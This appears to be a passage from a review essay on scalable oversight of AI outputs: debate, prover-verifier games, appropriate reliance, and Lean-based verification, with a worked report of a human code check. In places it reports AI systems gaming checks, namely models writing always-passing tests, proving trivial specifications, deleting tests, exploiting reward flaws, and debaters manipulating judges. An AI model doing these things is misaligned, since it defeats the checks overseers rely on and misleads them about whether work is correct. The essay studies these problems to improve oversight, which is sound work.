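Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding a critic clearly helped three of the five pairs of models they tested. The judges in those pairs accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often.

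For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also treated the critic's objection as testimony, summarising it instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checks what the critic says. Five pairs are too few to establish this, but it is plausible and probably applies to people too. If a critic claims that a function fails on the input [6,8,1], the reviewer should run the function on that input.

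They also found that the back-and-forth had no measurable benefit. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so on tasks like these, debate may be a resource-intensive form of critique assistance. Further rounds may still be useful in training. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training by debate. In one, debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they are rewarded. In the other, it made models better at mathematics but also taught debaters to manipulate the judge.

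### Prover-verifier games

The frameworks above mostly try to help the judge, whereas a prover-verifier game trains the model to write solutions that are easier to judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, could evaluate. Over several rounds of training, the prover sometimes has to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept, and sometimes a wrong one that will fool it. The verifier learns from both, so a persuasive style alone should become less effective.

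People don't take part in the game, but they are meant to benefit from it, because a solution that a small model can follow should also be easier for a person to follow. This main assumption could fail, since a small model can check fifty lines of routine algebra that a person would find tedious, and the person would prefer a five-line argument with an idea in it. Elasky and colleagues also point out that the training aims at clear reasoning and not directly at true conclusions.

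Wang and colleagues found that coding agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions, even when the agents succeed often. The extra length makes the changes harder to review, and a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't discourage it.

### Appropriate reliance

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, say that a person relies on an AI appropriately if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A person can't check everything, so they must also decide which outputs are worth checking.

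*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A person can match the AI's accuracy by accepting all its answers, so overruling it helps only if they correct more answers than they make wrong. For example, if an AI is right 90 times out of 100 and a person overrules it 12 times, correcting 4 mistakes and making 8 right answers wrong, together they are right 86 times.

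People also often accept too much, and the experiments with decision aids found that explanations can encourage this. Bowman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse when they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, therefore makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, and then shows the two side by side. This makes the reviewer's judgement more independent but saves little work, because the reviewer still has to do the whole evaluation.

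How much a check is worth depends on how likely a mistake is and how much damage it would do. As before, let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right and $a$ the rate of false accepts, and let $L$ be the cost of using a wrong output. Leaving aside right outputs that the check rejects, a check that costs $c$ is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)(1-a)L > c$$

If 5 percent of functions are wrong, a check catches three quarters of them, and a bug takes ten hours to fix, each check saves an average of 22.5 minutes of repair time. A fifteen-minute review is then worthwhile, but an hour's review isn't. If a bug would take 1,000 hours to fix, even a full day's review is worthwhile. People rarely know these numbers, but a rough guess is enough to see that a payment system needs more checking than a throwaway chart.

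Trębacz and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide which warnings their code reviewer should show to programmers. They want to maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking a warning takes a programmer ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A warning with a 50 percent chance of being right then saves 17.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20 percent chance wastes two. OpenAI's deployed reviewer leaves some possible bugs unreported for this reason, and because programmers tend to ignore a tool that is often wrong. When training models, the company prefers a checker that flags too much, since no person has to read the warnings.

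A silent reviewer means only that it found nothing worth reporting, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat this as a guarantee.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Most of these frameworks assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Sometimes this is clearly true. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. Similarly, Lean's kernel can quickly check a proof that took a long search to find, which is partly why some researchers want to count formal methods as scalable oversight. In other cases, checking is no easier. To check the total of a column of figures, for example, one usually has to add them up again.

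Saunders and colleagues compare the frameworks to classes of problems in computer science. A model that learns by imitating people can only learn to solve problems that people can solve. Learning from people's evaluations also lets it solve problems whose solutions people can recognise. With a critic or a debate, it can learn to solve even harder problems, because people only have to recognise a good objection. The comparison helps explain why the frameworks might work, but it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the critic finds an objection whenever one exists, and the experiments provide little support for either assumption.

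The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the output is right or wrong. A person who sees a function fail on a single input can be quite sure in rejecting it. To accept the function, they need a reason to think no such input exists, which is much harder to get. Critiques and debates are good at producing reasons to reject. When they produce none, the output may be correct, or the critic may have missed something.

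Trębacz and colleagues have some evidence that a model needs less computing to check code than to write it. Their reviewer used a small fraction of the computing that writing the code had taken, and it found a large share of the serious problems that earlier reviews had identified. But nobody knows how many problems those reviews missed. When the reviewer had less computing to use, its performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so the advantage may be smaller for the code that people most need to check.

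The premise is weakest for people when they check long proofs or unfamiliar code. A reader of a long proof has to follow every step, while its author may have needed only one new idea. A programmer who doesn't know a library can't tell from the code alone whether a call to it is safe, and the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT missed bugs partly for this reason. The frameworks differ in how they handle such cases.

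| Framework | What the person judges | What can be done when checking is too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | The task itself, with a model's help | Try the method on a similar task that experts can grade |
| Critique assistance | Whether a reported flaw is real | Have a model search for flaws, and accept that it may miss some |
| Process supervision | Single steps, during training | Split the work into smaller steps, if each can be judged alone |
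| Debate | Which side is right | Narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can check |
| Prover-verifier games | A solution written to be easy to follow | Train the model to write more checkable solutions |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether to accept, check or reject | Use the output only where a mistake would be cheap |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is too early to rank debate and process supervision for agents that do open-ended work. That seems right, because the best results for process supervision come from mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. An agent that spends a day reorganising a codebase makes many choices that are neither. A critic could still point out that one of those choices deleted a customer's records, and the user could check whether the records are missing.

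## How practitioners connect their routines to published research

People who check AI outputs sometimes describe their routines with terms from published research. A developer who reads an agent's changes one at a time may call it process supervision, and a mathematician who reads a Lean theorem may call it scalable oversight. Even an accurate label can mislead, because readers may assume that researchers have tested the routine and found that it works.

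### Miranda's case for Lean as scalable oversight

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) begins with a discussion in Miranda's lab about whether AI coding assistants improve research or only seem to. One colleague worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it. Another had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain it.

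Miranda replies that this worry is based on the idea that checking means one person reading everything. If a theorem is in Lean, the kernel checks the long proof, and the person checks only that the short statement matches what they meant. He calls this scalable oversight. For his argument to work, statements must be much shorter than proofs, the kernel must be reliable, checking a translation must take much less work than checking a proof, and formal language must be able to express most of what people care about.

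Miranda's example of a short statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The proof is hundreds of pages long. The example is close to the best possible case, since the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A new theorem may be just as short but depend on definitions that few people know. Miranda partly allows for this by saying that the reader must also understand the definitions and assumptions.

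The assumption about the kernel is the safest, provided someone checks the axioms. Miranda worries a little about Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements have no proof, and suggests that it may not matter if reality is continuous. But the theorem applies to any consistent formal system of Lean's kind, whatever the universe is like. It barely weakens his argument, since a true statement without a proof leads at worst to a false reject.

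Miranda is probably right that checking a translation usually takes less time than checking a proof. But a quick check can miss a lot, as when every model judge in Mei and Douglas's project overlooked contradictory assumptions. Miranda also says that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. His argument therefore depends less on how long readers take than on how often they catch wrong statements, for which he gives no figures.

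He described the problem more bluntly in an earlier post, *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026). In that workflow, an agent's output must pass tests, static checks or Lean before anyone accepts it. He warns that models can write tests that always pass, prove specifications that are trivially true, or quietly delete the tests.

The weakest assumption is that formal language can express most of what people care about. Miranda includes love among these things. Somebody could probably write a formal definition of love, but a person would still have to judge whether it was right, and people who disagree about love would disagree about the definition.

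Miranda's proposal fits the definition of scalable oversight, because it helps people supervise proofs they couldn't judge alone. But he cites no oversight experiment, and the best-known ones didn't test whether people can read formal statements. The LeanSide study comes closer, because it measured how often students caught mistranslations. However, the students were reading ordinary mathematics at undergraduate level, with a researcher beside them. Nobody seems to have run the same test on research-level Lean statements, so Miranda's idea is plausible but largely untested.

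### What authors say they checked

Even vote-counting rules, which should be relatively easy to formalise, can be ambiguous. *Counting by the Book* (Horowitz, 2026) translates Alaska's rules for ranked-choice elections, in which voters rank candidates and the weakest candidates drop out in turn, into Lean. One voter ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. The rules tell officials to count Begich's highest ranking and "disregard" the others, but they also say that two skipped rankings in a row make a ballot inactive. If the disregarded rankings count as skipped, the ballot becomes inactive once Begich drops out; otherwise it goes to Palin.

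Horowitz chose the second reading. She proved in Lean that her counting program produces exactly the outcomes her specification permits, but says that only a reader can judge whether the specification matches the law. She also built a second version that reproduces all 22 of Alaska's published multi-round reports. Across 115 contests, the two versions treated 75 ballots differently but elected the same winners. Comparing them exposed a disagreement that Lean could not have detected, though it doesn't settle which reading is correct.

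Her account of the AI's part is unusually specific. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the AI coding, mainly helping to construct proofs, and GPT-6 Astra helped occasionally. The people on the project "either wrote or personally reviewed all major formal definitions and theorem statements". The paper also lists what they took on trust, including the published ballot records and the program that reads them into Lean.

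A reader can't tell from the word "major" alone which definitions nobody reviewed, and a small definition can matter a great deal. In 72 of the 75 disputed ballots, the difference depends on how the rules treat repeated marks for a candidate, including whether such a mark leaves a ranking blank. Horowitz clearly reviewed this rule, because she discusses it at length.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) introduces Lean to engineers who build models of systems from measured data. Claude Code helped write the Lean code, and the authors reviewed the statements and compared them with the original results. They report that every theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved steps.

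One of those original results, a lemma in a standard textbook, needed a correction. The lemma gives conditions for recovering random noise from the disturbance it causes. Suppose each disturbance is the current noise value minus half the previous one. If the noise values are ..., 4, 2, 1, ½, ..., every disturbance is zero, and the lemma's formula returns zero instead of the noise. The lemma is true with probability one, but not for every possible sequence. Lean didn't find this counterexample, but it rejected a change in the order of an infinite sum until someone justified it, which led the authors to the missing condition.

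The textbook's exact wording would have been too strong a claim, so the authors had to decide what the lemma should state, as well as whether the Lean version matched it. They don't mention this decision in their verification statement, but they explain it in full in the paper and print both versions of the lemma.

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) tried to minimize the human's role. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof and another looks for errors, for up to 15 rounds. If the verifier accepts the proof, the prover translates it into Lean. A person then checks that the premises and conclusion of the Lean version match the original theorem, and Lean checks the proof itself.

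They show that if neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the Lean proof is a valid proof of the theorem. This guarantee does not cover the prose proof. For one conjecture about cyclic numbers, a class of whole numbers that includes the primes, they mark the prose proof as wrong but the Lean certificate as correct. The Lean version may have avoided the mistake. But a certificate might also cover only part of a proof, because at first they had the AI tool assume, as axioms, any steps it could find on the web.

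The paper's abstract describes a planned procedure in which Lean verifies the final proof and a person verifies the match. In the November 2025 version, however, only five of the 20 proofs and refutations about cyclic numbers had a Lean certificate, and a notice on the first page warns readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet. Anyone citing the paper as an example of human verification should mention the notice.

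GPT-5 was poor at writing Lean, so a person had to write most of the Lean code, and the work took much longer than expected. This is only slight evidence against Miranda's claim that Lean is now within practical reach, since newer models are much better at writing it.

Le Duc and Liberti compare the exchange between their two models to an "interactive proof", in which a verifier tests a prover's claim with random challenges. Computer scientists can prove limits on how often such a verifier will be fooled. Le Duc and Liberti call the resemblance "just an analogy rather than a correspondence", partly because chance affects their prover as well as their verifier. Without this caveat, a reader might think the same limits apply to GPT-5.

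### Code-Test-Prove

Software developers also combine these methods. In Code-Test-Prove, a workflow from a developer who publishes as GasStationManager, an AI agent alternates between writing code, testing it on generated inputs and proving parts of it correct in Lean.

An early trial shows why it helps to have both tests and proofs. Claude wrote code for alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its choice. The code passed about ten random tests against correct answers from a simpler, slower program, and the developer thought it looked correct. While trying to prove it correct, the developer got stuck and realised that the code was wrong. Another 200 tests then produced one failure. If about one input in 200 exposes a bug, ten random tests have only a 5 percent chance of finding it.

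In *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning*, the developer compares the Code-Test-Prove workflow with Draft-Sketch-Prove, an approach from research on mathematical proof. Draft-Sketch-Prove turns an argument into a formal outline that leaves out the proofs of individual steps, which automatic tools then try to fill in. The comparison of the designs is fair, but it doesn't show that Code-Test-Prove produces correct programs, and the developer doesn't claim that it does.

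However, the post defines formal reasoning unusually broadly, as any reasoning that can get feedback from a formal verifier. By this definition, a model writing an ordinary prose argument would be reasoning formally if it could consult Lean, even if no program had checked the prose. Anyone who cites a study of "formal reasoning" therefore needs to check how the study defines the term.

*Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (2025), which demonstrates a related tool, describes the tool's guarantee more precisely. The user supplies a specification, a model writes the code and a proof, and a program called SafeVerify checks the result. If it passes, the code is "guaranteed to satisfy the specification". The guarantee is rightly limited to the specification, which could still be wrong.

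A related project, *FormalizeWithTest*, reuses a task's test cases to check the specification itself. This is a good idea, but right answers alone aren't enough. The specification that required only a sorted output would accept [1, 3, 3], the right answer for [3, 1, 3]. Exposing the missing condition also requires a wrong answer that the specification should reject, such as the empty list.

### A study of people formalising proofs

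In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from AI when they formalise proofs and how they use it. In late 2025, they surveyed mathematics students and researchers, recruited through social media, mailing lists and teachers of Lean. Of the 40 respondents, 31 had relevant experience and gave usable answers.

Only 27 respondents gave a meaningful answer about how much control people should keep. The reported percentages imply that 18 wanted to keep high-level control while using AI and four never wanted to use AI. These 22 are 81.5 percent of the 27, although the paper reports 81.7.

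The user study, held earlier in 2025, had seven participants. Each had to translate the statements and written proofs of six mathematical problems into Lean. They did three problems in one week with any AI tools they liked, and three in another week without AI, in random order. They could use the Lean compiler in both weeks. Experienced Lean users graded the answers, marking one correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

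Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 50). Participants took an estimated 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer, so the study could easily have missed a large effect on time in either direction. No participant solved the hardest problem.

Six of the seven used more than one AI tool. Five did most of the formalising themselves and used AI for small jobs, such as completing a line or finding a lemma. One combined several tools more elaborately. Another left most of the work to AI and got only one problem right, but this person had little experience with Lean or mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about delegation in general.

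The study is good evidence that AI tools helped these people, but weaker evidence about how well they checked the tools' output. The grades don't show how often participants accepted a bad suggestion or rejected a good one. The study also had no AI-only condition, so it can't show how much human control contributed.

*Lea* (2026), which presents an AI system for formalising mathematics, cites the study as a reason to let mathematicians steer. It repeats the figure of 81.7 percent, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of people out of 27. The slip is too small to matter, but it suggests that the figure was copied without being recalculated. The citation is otherwise reasonable, because the survey asked people in this field what they wanted. But the survey doesn't show that steering makes the results more accurate, and its participants used tools that predate most agents of this kind.

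*Lea* also reports its own trial, in which the system produced a complete Lean proof of a result about the "Durfee square". A person sent 28 messages during the trial, one of which contained a substantive correction. But one proof can't show how often a user would miss a mistake that needed correcting.

### When a citation supports a routine

A developer may cite a paper to credit the source of an idea, which requires only that the idea came from there. If the developer cites it as evidence that a routine catches mistakes, the paper should have studied the same kind of output, the same kind of checker, the same medium and work of similar difficulty, and it should have measured how often the checker was wrong.

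Suppose a developer reads every step a coding agent takes and cites process supervision research as support. The best-known study, by Lightman and colleagues, compares with this routine as follows.

| Question | The study | The developer's routine |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | Solutions to mathematics problems, divided into lines | Edits and commands from a coding agent |
| Who checks it? | A model trained on people's labels | The developer |
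| In what medium? | Written mathematics | Code, and the agent's description of its work |
| How difficult is it? | Problems with known answers | Open-ended changes to a large program |
| What errors were measured? | How often the chosen solution had a wrong final answer | None |

The routine and the study both divide work into steps but have little else in common. In the study, people read steps only to label them for training the model. The study did not test whether a person who reads an agent's steps will catch its mistakes. The developer can accurately say that process supervision inspired the routine, but not that the study shows the routine works.

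A more relevant experiment had 385 developers accept or reject code revisions, and the researchers knew which revisions were wrong. Its results are less encouraging, because developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Reading every line may also satisfy a project's contribution policy, but a policy that requires reading isn't evidence that reading catches errors.

The developer could also measure the routine directly. A colleague could plant one realistic mistake in each of 20 changes and mix them with sound ones. If the developer approves five of the 20 faulty changes, the estimated rate of false accepts is 25 percent. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. That range is wide, but it is based on the developer's own performance of the task in question. The share of sound changes the developer rejects would give an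 estimate of the rate of false rejects.

A study doesn't have to match a routine perfectly. Results on other programming languages or slightly older models may still be informative, and the developer can explain why the difference probably doesn't matter. It is harder to justify citing a study that never measured the checker's errors, because it has no result about reliability to apply to the routine.

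### An accurate report

Ben's manager wanted to know whether he had read the function that went out on Friday. If it was a corrected version of the function with the stray set, Ben's report might look like this.

| | |
|---|---|
| What was checked | The four-line function `common`, written by Claude, in the version released on Friday |
| By whom | Ben, who did not write the request to Claude. Nobody else reviewed it |
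| Against what | The request: return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats |
| By what means | Ben read every line. He ran three examples whose answers he had worked out beforehand, including [6, 8, 1] as both lists. He also compared the function with a slower one he had written himself, on 1,000 random pairs of lists of up to 50 whole numbers. All the results matched |
| Left unchecked | Longer lists, lists containing anything other than whole numbers, speed, and whether the people who use the function want repeats removed. Claude's own tests passed, but Ben did not read them |

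If the report had said only that Ben "followed human-in-the-loop best practice", the manager couldn't have told whether he had read the code or just clicked a button. From this report, she can see that nobody has asked the users about repeats and decide whether to ask them. If the function later has to handle names instead of numbers, she will also know that Friday's check didn't cover names.

Ben includes the entry about Claude's tests because a manager might otherwise count them as a second check. He doesn't know whether they test the right things, so he reports that they passed but doesn't present this as strong evidence. He also states that he wrote the slower function himself. If Claude had written both functions, they could have shared a mistake, and 1,000 matching results would have meant less.

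Ben could cite research too. The faulty version that Liu and colleagues printed is a good reason to test the list [6, 8, 1], but it isn't evidence that the new function is correct.
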